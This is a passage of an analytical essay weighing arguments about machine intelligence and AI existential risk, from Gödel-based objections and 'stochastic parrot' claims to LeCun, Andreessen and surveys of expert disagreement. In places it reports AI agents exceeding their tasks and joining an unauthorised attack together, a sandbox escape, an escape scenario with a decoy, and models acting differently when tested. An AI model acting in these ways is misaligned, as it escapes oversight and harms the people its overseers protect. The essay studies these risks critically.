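Line 2 requires that human methods of proof be sound and that people know they are. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that the idea of knowing one's own soundness by itself leads to a contradiction. Others doubted that mathematicians are sound at all. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody exposed its error until 1890.

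Penrose (1996) answers both objections. He avoids Chalmers's contradiction by considering only sentences stating that a particular computation never stops. He replies that mathematicians' mistakes can be corrected, and that he is interested in what mathematicians could see in principle. He warns that calling even this ideal reasoning unsound threatens all the science that depends on mathematics. He accepts that it is logically possible that people run a sound algorithm whose soundness they cannot recognise, but he finds this far-fetched because our ancestors had no need for an algorithm that could handle such advanced mathematics.

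The reply about mistakes succeeds against the objection from Kempe, but it doesn't distinguish people from machines, which can also check and correct their work. The success of science shows that the methods scientists actually use are reliable, but not that we know all our possible methods of proof to be sound. Gottlob Frege trusted the axioms of his theory of sets until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them. Even if Penrose is right that evolution gave people a general ability to reason instead of a special algorithm for mathematics, that ability might still be computable.

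Penrose complains that many critics are sure his argument is flawed before they have found the flaw, because they are convinced that minds are computers. That reasoning begs the question against him. The objection to line 2 doesn't depend on this belief, since a person with no view about minds can ask how we know that we are sound.

*Provability of Consistency* (2026) criticises the argument in another way, arguing that Gödel's unprovable statement of consistency is stronger than consistency requires and that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency in a different sense. If so, machines lack the limitation that Lucas and Penrose describe. But they still cannot prove Gödel's original statement, and Lucas needs only one difference between minds and machines.

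Gödel concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. The argument gives a neutral reader reason to believe a similarly cautious conclusion, that mathematicians do not use an algorithm they can know to be sound. Penrose noted that none of the nine commentators he was answering had disputed this conclusion.

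### The computer-checked proofs of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. In September, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours, although a mathematician disputes where their method came from. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than in all the years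 from 1992 to 2025.

These results don't refute Lucas or Penrose. Lean's rules form a formal system, and neither denied that a machine can prove theorems within such a system. Lean has its own Gödel sentence, which cannot be proved in Lean. Penrose had also pointed out that a computer can check whether a proof follows the rules, but that someone still has to judge whether the rules are sound.

However, the results weaken a broader claim that people often draw from the Gödel argument, that deep mathematics requires an insight no computation can supply. A program that tried every possible proof would eventually find the right one, but it would take unrealistically long, so these systems must have had some way of recognising promising ideas. The Riemann hypothesis is even equivalent to the kind of sentence Penrose discusses, since a program could search for a counterexample and stop only if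 it found one. A defender of the claim could credit the crucial insight to Alpöge, who guided the approach, but Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proofs also count against the idea that AI can respond only to what its training material covers, because no training text contained them. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that this evidence is limited, since mathematics has strict rules, unlike a playground or a battlefield. Even if Lucas is right that every machine has a Gödel sentence it cannot prove, an AI doesn't need to prove that sentence to break into a bank. Simon notes that coping with the world might involve only abilities that a computer can have.

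### Form and meaning

A language model learns from strings of words, and nobody shows it the things that the words refer to. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller concluded that training on form alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". Their argument is roughly:

1. A language model trains only on form, meaning text.
2. Nothing can learn meaning from form alone.
3. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

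If "meaning" includes a connection to something outside language, line 2 is nearly true by definition. The conclusion is then about what the model has had contact with, not what it will fail to do. If "knowing the meaning" of a word is instead being able to use it correctly, line 2 implies failures that a reader can look for. Bender and Koller, for example, predicted that no such model would learn to add three and five. Someone who uses the first definition to support line 2 and then concludes that models will fail at practical tasks is equivocating.

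Line 1 has also become less accurate. Guerzhoy says that Bender and Koller left open the possibility that a model could learn meaning if it also trained on images, or on computer code together with the results of running it. Developers now train models on both, so a critic of today's systems needs a different argument.

Bender and three colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021. It suggests that a model repeats likely sequences of words without understanding them. If someone argues that a model cannot understand because it is a stochastic parrot, and calls it a parrot because it cannot understand, the argument is circular. A reader can check for this by replacing the label with the facts that are supposed to justify it.

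Guerzhoy suggests that the phrase rests on a comparison with n-gram models, an older technology. An n-gram model chooses each word using counts of what usually follows a fixed number of preceding words. If it uses only the last four words or digits, it cannot reliably add two twenty-digit numbers, because it has no access to the other digits it needs. The claim that language models have the same limitation does not beg the question, since anyone can test it, but the evidence is against it. Researchers have trained even small networks of the modern type to do arithmetic, and a system that only stitched together familiar phrases would not have proved the Riemann hypothesis.

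The linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors combined both kinds of argument in a 2023 article about ChatGPT. They wrote that such programs may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk to people. This is a good test because a correct reading would count against their claim. They also wrote that "true intelligence" is capable of moral thinking and that ChatGPT is not. Unless they say what a program would have to do to show moral thinking, they can reject any example by saying it isn't "true" intelligence.

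### Five kinds of "cannot"

Guerzhoy sorts claims about what language models cannot do into five kinds. He reads them all as claims about producing language at a human level.

| Kind of claim | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No program could do it | The Gödel argument |
| Intractable | A program could do it, but would take far too long | The philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument about the frame problem |
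| Unlearnable | A fast program exists, but a model cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data | Yann LeCun's argument about world models; the Ingenia theorem |
| Unrepresentable | A model of this design could not contain the right program | The comparison with n-gram models |
| Category error | Producing language is not computation at all | Bender and Koller's claim about form and meaning |

The frame problem is to work out which facts an action leaves unchanged, and solving it exactly is intractable in general. Fodor thought that human-level thinking requires a solution. But people don't always solve it exactly, so Guerzhoy reads Fodor as claiming only that the task may be intractable, which needs much less support than claiming that it is.

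LeCun argues that language models lack a model of how the world works. Guerzhoy classifies this as a claim about learning, because mathematical results suggest that a large enough network could represent such a model. He finds that surprisingly many sceptical arguments are claims about learning. Landgrebe and Smith's argument that nobody could gather adequate training data for conversation is also one.

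The classification shows what each critic would have to prove and which claims evidence could overturn. A system that did the task would refute any of the first four claims, but no performance could refute the fifth. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that some people accept that language models have passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, but still deny that the models are intelligent. These people may be right about the nature of thought, but a claim that no behaviour could refute also predicts no behaviour, so it gives a neutral reader no reason to expect AI to be weak or safe.

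### "Brains are physical, so it is coming"

People who expect AGI have a short argument of their own:

1. Human brains are physical, and they produce intelligence.
2. Whatever a physical brain does, a machine could do. (Unstated.)
3. So machine intelligence is possible.
4. If it is possible, people will build it. (Unstated.)
5. So machine intelligence is coming.

Someone who believes in an immaterial soul will reject line 1, but it has independent support, for instance from the effects of brain injuries and anaesthetics on thought. Landgrebe and Smith themselves accept that complex systems obey the laws of physics.

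Line 2 depends on what counts as a machine. If any physical device does, the line is easy to accept, because a brain that scientists assembled from living cells would be a machine. But the people who make this argument usually mean a computer. They therefore also need the premise that a computer can reproduce the behaviour of any physical system, which is a physical version of the Church–Turing thesis. Penrose agrees that the brain is physical but rejects this premise, because he thinks physics includes processes that no computer can reproduce. Replying that the brain is obviously a kind of computer would beg the question against him. A better reply is that computers already simulate many physical processes, and nobody has found one in the brain that they could not simulate in principle. This gives a neutral reader good reason to accept line 3, though not to be certain of it.

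Line 4 has much less support, because what is possible in principle may still be out of reach. The AI researchers Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel wrote in 2007 that AGI "appears by all known science to be quite possible" and called it merely an engineering problem, though a very difficult one. Landgrebe and Smith object that people who write this way have not looked for mathematical obstacles and ruled them out. They have a point, because inferring that there is no obstacle from the fact that none is known is the same mistake as inferring that no model is possible from the fact that none is known.

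So the argument gives a neutral reader reason to believe only the weaker conclusion that machine intelligence is possible. It gives no evidence about when AGI will arrive, since someone who expects it in 2030 can accept that brains are physical, and so can someone who expects it in 2300.

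## Arguments that the risk can be set aside

Someone can accept that human-level AI is coming and still think catastrophe deserves little attention. This view appears far more often in interviews and opinion pieces than in philosophy journals. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Torben Swoboda and six colleagues therefore reconstructed three arguments for it. They judged that none gives a compelling reason to discount existential risk, by which they mainly mean the risk of human extinction.

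### Distraction from present harms

As Swoboda and colleagues set it out, the Distraction Argument is roughly:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI is doing now.
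3. So it distracts from those harms.

Critics of the argument mostly doubt the causal claims in line 1. Investment in generative AI nearly octupled from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but the arrival of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry. Executives have dominated policy debates in other industries too, and tobacco and energy companies typically played risks down. It is also not obvious that politicians have neglected present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

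Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased text from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction. Their political evidence also dates from 2024. Members of Congress have since proposed several bills about the most advanced models, and that evidence can't show what those bills displaced.

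Even if line 3 is true, concluding that catastrophe should get less attention requires two more premises: that attention is a fixed sum, and that catastrophe deserves less of it than it gets now. Calling something a distraction already assumes that it deserves less attention. If a doctor treating a broken wrist notices a lump and orders a scan, the scan takes time away from the wrist, but only someone who already thought the lump harmless would call it a distraction.

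A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this assumption when it contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk with discussion of "actual risks". Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replies that we can care about both, and that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests the record of commercial flying, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude limit on acceptable risk, and doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to be that sure. His rule shows how confident a person must be before they stop looking for a danger, but it doesn't make the danger more likely.

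The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also makes the distraction argument, but she defends the missing premise. She calls the destruction of humanity very unlikely and doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values. A neutral reader would need evidence for this claim that enough intelligence brings good goals.

Suppose attention really is fixed, and a regulator has ten inspectors to assign. If they work on present harms, they will prevent 5 units of harm. If they work on catastrophe, they will lower its probability by 0.01 percentage points, which prevents 10 units on average if a catastrophe would do 100,000 units of harm. A regulator who thinks the inspectors would lower the probability by only 0.001 points should expect them to prevent 1 unit and should assign them to present harms. So even if attention is fixed, the best assignment depends on how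 likely catastrophe is and how much anyone can do about it.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether attention to one of these risks reduces concern about the other. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

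| Effect of reading the existential-risk headlines | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The researchers tested many hypotheses, so they adjusted their results for the chance that some would look significant by luck. Afterward, only the two figures for existential harm and the +0.18 remained statistically significant. The −0.42, which would be expected if the distraction argument were right, narrowly missed significance (adjusted P = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05) and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than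 existential ones.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a person can rate both risks highly, but a foundation can't spend the same money on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and agenda-setting. If extinction messages are also poor at mobilising people, as *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports, they may not take much public attention away from other issues.

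Work on AI's present harms may not compete with work on existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other existential risks worse. For instance, if AI-generated lies left governments less able to cooperate, the next pandemic or nuclear crisis would be more dangerous, so work against those lies would reduce both present harm and existential risk.

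The Distraction Argument persuades people to set catastrophic risk aside only if they already think the risk is small or that nothing can be done about it. For a neutral reader, it supports only the weaker conclusion that anyone who funds work on catastrophic risk should check what that work displaces.

### Human frailty

Other critics think the real danger is people. They point to careless developers, malicious users and what the computer scientist Noel Sharkey calls "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct their reasoning as the Argument from Human Frailty, which in shortened form is:

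1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. So people can reduce that risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. People have other good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
4. So there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios in which AI takes over.

It is unclear what counts as a "frailty" in line 1. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who work separately and carefully, but whose combined results are dangerous. A defender can reply that failing to coordinate is also a frailty. But if every mistake or gap in knowledge counts, line 1 is trivially true of any technology. "Reducing the relevant frailties" would then include learning how to give an AI the right goals, which is the kind of research that is unnecessary according to line 4.

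Line 2 is also less helpful than it sounds, because a necessary condition can be very hard to remove. A house fire needs oxygen, for example, but removing the oxygen from houses isn't a practical way to prevent fires. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people can overcome their limitations well enough. They note that leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun assess the danger so differently that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong.

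Only an unworried reader would grant the step to line 4. Suppose that better regulation and more careful engineering would halve the risk. Someone who had put the risk at 0.01% would lower that to 0.005% and might reasonably decide that no further work was needed. Someone who had put it at 5% would lower that to 2.5%, which is high enough to justify a good deal of further work. The argument gives a neutral reader reason to believe only that familiar measures against human error and malice would reduce many serious risks from AI. Swoboda and colleagues call this an important truth.

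### Chances to intervene

The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument starts from the more worrying assumption that a superintelligence might one day exist and have goals that conflict with ours. But before it could destroy us, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it get access to weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off. Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer is "don't build one", and people could also choose differently at each of the other points.

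Swoboda and colleagues state the conclusion as the claim that humans can prevent an existential threat. A reader would need the much stronger claim that humans *will* prevent it in order to stop worrying. The missing premise is that people will recognise the danger and act in time, and someone who is undecided about catastrophe will probably be undecided about that too.

People have missed such chances before, even when those with the best information raised the alarm. Price recalls the night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in 1986, when engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in its booster rockets, argued for hours that the cold made a launch too dangerous. Their managers at first agreed and recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, the managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven people on board. NASA's management said it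 aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

Having many checkpoints helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If people have a 50% chance of stopping a dangerous system at each of five independent checkpoints, they have about a 97% chance of stopping it somewhere. If there is also a 20% chance that nobody can recognise the danger in advance, the overall chance falls to about 78%, and adding more checkpoints could never raise it above 80%.

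Swoboda and colleagues have little hope for the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. They argue that it could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems and make backup copies of itself before anyone tried to shut it down. These are real possibilities, but the argument for them rests mainly on the definition of a superintelligence, which does not give a neutral reader enough reason to dismiss the later checkpoints.

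Blake Richards and colleagues' defence of those checkpoints has a similar weakness. They argue that a superintelligence would preserve humanity because it would need us as much as we need plants that produce oxygen. But people who depend on plants still clear forests, and the superintelligence would have this reason to preserve humanity only while it needed us.

The decision whether to build a superintelligence at all looks more promising. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that developers would recognise a dangerous system beforehand or cooperate to prevent one, and note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter. OpenAI's pause after the sandbox escape of September 2026 is somewhat more encouraging, because it shows that a company can stop when it notices a problem. It doesn't show that competitors would stop together, or that they would stop before a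 danger had caused an incident.

So the argument gives a neutral reader reason to believe that catastrophe is avoidable, but it is a poor reason to ignore the risk, because people can use a checkpoint only if someone is watching for danger when they reach it.

### Clever enough to destroy us, too stupid to understand us

Marc Andreessen thinks that people who fear AI contradict themselves. In the paraphrase that *Why They Disagree* gives, they imagine systems that are capable enough to destroy the world and yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following would derail them. An obvious target is the story of a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everyone into paperclips. Written out for that story, the charge is:

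1. An AI able to destroy the world would understand what people meant by their instructions.
2. An AI that destroyed the world by following its instructions blindly would not understand what people meant by them.
3. So no AI could destroy the world in that way.

Line 1 is plausible, since an AI that could outwit people would need a good idea of what they wanted. The usual reply is to reject line 2, because understanding a wish is different from wanting to fulfil it. A tax lawyer who exploits a loophole may know exactly what the legislators intended. On this view, the mistake is in the goal that training gave the AI, not in its understanding. The AI might later learn what its developers had meant, but have no desire to change its goal to match.

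This reply relies only on the modest reading of the orthogonality thesis, on which a highly intelligent system *could* have a bad goal. Andreessen claims that the story is impossible, so showing that it is possible answers him. Someone who holds that full moral understanding always produces good conduct will reject even the modest reading, but conflicting with that disputed theory does not make the story self-contradictory. But anyone who uses the reply to predict that a real AI would have a bad goal is assuming what they need to show.

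An AI can understand its instructions without following them. The OpenAI agents behind the July 2026 attack, for example, knew they were exceeding their assigned tasks.

The charge that stories about AI catastrophe depend on a stupid AI doesn't fit every such story. *Why They Disagree* compares Andreessen's reasoning with an escape scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI finds security flaws, exploits them without asking anyone for help because asking might raise the alarm, and leaves a decoy behind to hide its escape. A reader can doubt every step, but none of them requires the AI to be stupid.

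Andreessen's charge therefore gives a neutral reader reason to believe only that a very capable AI is unlikely to destroy the world through a simple misunderstanding. It does not show that the fear of AI is incoherent.

### A drive to dominate

Andreessen also calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", as AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) reports, because AI is not a living being shaped by billions of years of evolution. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more detailed version of this argument in a March 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. It is roughly:

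1. An intelligent system wants to dominate others only if that desire is hardwired into it.
2. Evolution hardwired it into social species such as humans, chimpanzees and wolves, but developers have strong incentives to make AI submissive.
3. So AI will not want to dominate us.
4. So AI will not take over.

LeCun supports line 1 with the example of orangutans. He considers them almost as smart as humans but says they have no desire to dominate because they are not a social species. Readers can check this example without holding any view about AI, and it is a fair reply to anyone who thinks intelligence alone makes a creature want power. LeCun also partly agrees with Bostrom here, since both separate how intelligent a system is from what it wants.

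The step from line 3 to line 4 needs the unstated premise that only a system with a desire to dominate would take over. That premise contradicts instrumental convergence, the claim that an agent might seek power as a means to some other goal. For example, people have destroyed much of the orangutans' forest to grow palm oil, without any desire to dominate orangutans. A reader who hasn't already rejected instrumental convergence has no reason to grant the premise.

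Line 2 is also weaker than it looks. LeCun concedes that language models are not controllable. His reassurance applies to a different design, which he calls objective-driven AI. Such a system would have to satisfy built-in rules such as "obey humans". He says that these rules will not be simple to design and that some will fail and need correction. According to Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), he still considers language models a dead end on the path to human-level intelligence. If he is wrong about that, the most capable systems may be language models, which he considers uncontrollable.

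An incentive to build obedient AI doesn't guarantee success, either. Robert Wiblin reports that Yoshua Bengio, who like LeCun has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, is disturbed by the unintended goals and willingness to lie he sees in today's AI systems. Bengio fears that companies are losing a "cat-and-mouse game" to remove these traits. LeCun's argument gives a neutral reader reason to believe only that AI systems won't automatically want power for its own sake.

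### Do countermeasures always appear?

LeCun also described a cat and mouse game in his Lex Fridman Podcast interview, but as a reason for optimism. He said that throughout history, "whenever there is a progress someplace, there is a countermeasure." He argued that if a hostile government built an AI to manipulate voters, each voter's AI assistant would block its messages like a spam filter. If one AI went rogue, he said, well-behaved ones could police it. He also compared AI to jet engines, which engineers made extremely reliable over decades without first discovering a general theory of engine safety.

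The historical record supports a weaker claim than "whenever". Many countermeasures arrived only after great harm. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. Some dangers still have no good technical defence. No country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, and the main protection has been the threat of retaliation.

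Lex Fridman, the interviewer, raised nuclear weapons, pointing out that it mattered a great deal who built them first. LeCun answered that AI will develop gradually and that each breakthrough will spread quickly. He said that others reproduced AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, within three months. That may be true, but his argument now depends on a forecast about how AI will spread. Someone who expects one developer to gain a large lead has no reason to accept that forecast just because countermeasures to other technologies appeared.

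LeCun also mentions the Pessimist Archive, a website that collects old newspaper warnings about new technology, such as the fear that train passengers couldn't breathe above 50 kilometres an hour. These examples show that people often fear new things for bad reasons. But a collection of false alarms can't show how often alarms are false, because it leaves out warnings that proved right, such as the Challenger engineers'. A list made up only of correct warnings that were ignored would be just as misleading, because it would leave out the false alarms.

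The comparison with jet engines depends on two conditions that may not hold for AI. Engineers could study a failed engine and improve the next one, but people might not recover from the worst kind of AI failure. An engine also can't recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, as some AI models may. LeCun calls it ridiculous to think that getting AI slightly wrong would kill us. He is probably right about today's systems, but the dispute is about systems powerful enough to stop people from correcting them.

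His AI police would have to be trustworthy and unlikely to share the flaws of the systems they police. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents joined the same unauthorised attack instead of stopping one another. The attack shows that having many AI systems is no protection if they misbehave together, but it doesn't rule out AI police, because nobody had assigned these agents to police each other.

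*Why They Disagree* lists three basic disagreements between LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, one of which is whether the pattern of countermeasures appearing for past risks extends to unrecoverable ones. Past recoveries can't settle this, because we would expect to see them whether or not people could recover from an AI takeover. Only someone who already thinks AI failures will be recoverable has reason to treat "countermeasures always appear" as covering this case. The record gives a neutral reader good reason to expect people to respond to AI harms they survive, but almost no evidence about a harm that would take away their ability to respond.

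## Whom the arguments persuade in practice

An argument that gives a neutral reader good reason to change their mind may leave most people unmoved, and a bad argument may convince them. Most specialists, for example, took years to accept good evidence that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) that language models can talk people into believing conspiracy theories.

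A question-begging argument can persuade people who trust the speaker, because they accept the disputed premise on the speaker's word. A good argument can fail to persuade people because they don't follow it or have already taken it into account. So we can't tell whether an argument begs the question from how many people it converts. We get better evidence when undecided people understand the argument, stay undecided, and all object to the same premise. That premise may lack independent support, although the arguer may just have left the support out.

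### What podcast guests leave unsaid

*Why They Disagree*, by Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong (first posted in December 2025, revised in September 2026), covers almost every episode of Lex Fridman's podcast from 2018 to March 2026. The researchers used language models because that many episodes would be hard to read closely. Two models, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, separately summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. A third, GPT-4.1, compared the summaries with the transcript and merged them. The first two models then picked out each conclusion, listed the premises behind it, labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement, and marked whether the guest had stated it or only implied it. GPT-4.1 again made the final choice.

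Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% rested on at least one unstated premise. Guests stated 95% of their forecasts but left about a third of their causal claims unstated. They left definitions and value judgements unstated most often.

The 76% does not measure question-begging, since a missing premise may be obvious and well supported. The figure also depends on the models' judgement. They filled gaps on the assumption that the guest meant to be coherent, so they may have supplied a better or worse premise than the one the guest had in mind.

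Two doctoral students checked the extraction on 30 summaries, writing out the arguments themselves before reviewing the models' versions. In November 2025, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. In June 2026, after the researchers had revised the system, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented. The second check used the same 30 summaries as the first, so it doesn't show how well the revised system handles new ones. The students also worked from summaries that models had written, so they could not catch anything the summaries had dropped or distorted.

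### Where opponents part ways

The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different guest, including guests who had never spoken to each other. The models classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. Within those pairs, the researchers looked for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

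| Kind of premise | Share of the premises in the paired arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Opponents cite many facts but argue comparatively little about them. About two-thirds of their root disagreements are about what causes what and what will happen, and only a small share are about definitions. The same method found relatively more disagreement about values when guests discussed AI companions, which suggests that the models can detect such disagreement even though speakers often leave their values unstated. But that sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

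A neutral reader can hope to find evidence for premises that are causal claims or forecasts. These are also the premises that someone undecided about catastrophe is most likely to be unsure of.

The researchers also counted the causal stories on each side. Twelve speakers told the leading pessimistic story, that a misaligned superintelligence will pursue goals that have no place for humans. Ten optimists argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. An argument about an AI's goals, however good, won't persuade a listener who doubts that anyone will soon build such an AI.

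### Eight weeks of discussion in 2023

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, arranged for 22 people to answer informed opponents at length, something podcast guests rarely have to do. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out exactly where and why they disagree.

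Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on forecasting questions, and the other two were experts in relevant subjects. The 11 worried participants were all experts. Over eight weeks, both groups read, wrote forecasts and talked online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

During the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the project's arguments were not why they changed their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement.

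Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Yet the Institute expected the answer to narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points between the two groups by only about 1.2 points. The sceptics' other leading cruxes were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking, while the worried group's were about progress in alignment research. Near-term economic effects, though much discussed, were a weak crux.

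The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of the disagreement was about speed, since the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

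Such stubbornness occurs in other fields too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

The 2023 estimates are out of date because AI agents have since become far more capable. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents is close to the kind of evidence the sceptics said they would respond to, although it didn't show that agents could avoid shutdown. Nobody appears to have asked the same 22 people whether the attack changed their views.

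The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes its current three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause one by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. These figures cannot show whether the two sides have converged since 2023, because the people and the question were different then.

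The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. So the sceptics' low 2023 estimates of existential catastrophe probably don't reflect a general habit among superforecasters of dismissing harm from AI.

### One argument at a time

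People who have spent years on a question may be unusually hard to persuade. The research group AI Impacts instead tested arguments on ordinary Americans, using the ten short ones it had collected in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The argument about "competent non-aligned agents" makes much the same case as Carlsmith's six steps, but in four lines. One line is that people won't work out how to give AI systems goals compatible with human welfare. Anyone undecided about the conclusion is likely to be undecided about that line too, and this short version includes no evidence for it.

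In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and then estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

That gap is hard to distinguish from chance. If each of the roughly 175 people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a gap this large would still appear about 7% of the time. The pollsters also included an eleventh "argument", which said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the worst at raising estimates. This suggests many of them were not responding to the reasoning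 at all.

Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control raised readers' risk estimates most, ahead of arguments about hostile or indifferent new agents. The appeal to expert opinion did worst. One commenter suggested this was because the argument mentioned a 5% chance of extinction as an example, while the median participant had started at 11%. The ranking is tentative because only about 45 people read each argument.

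Adding counterarguments had a larger effect. In an early round with 40 participants, each argument came with objections, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. The objections may have exposed premises that readers would otherwise have accepted without thinking, or readers may have taken the mere presence of objections as a sign that the argument was weak.

### An evening at Harvard

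A longer presentation seems to shift people's views more. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Soares discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

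| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People new to the arguments changed their views the most, but this doesn't help much in judging the arguments. We should expect it if the arguments are good, because people who already knew them had already taken them into account, but also if the arguments are weak and newcomers are less able to see why.

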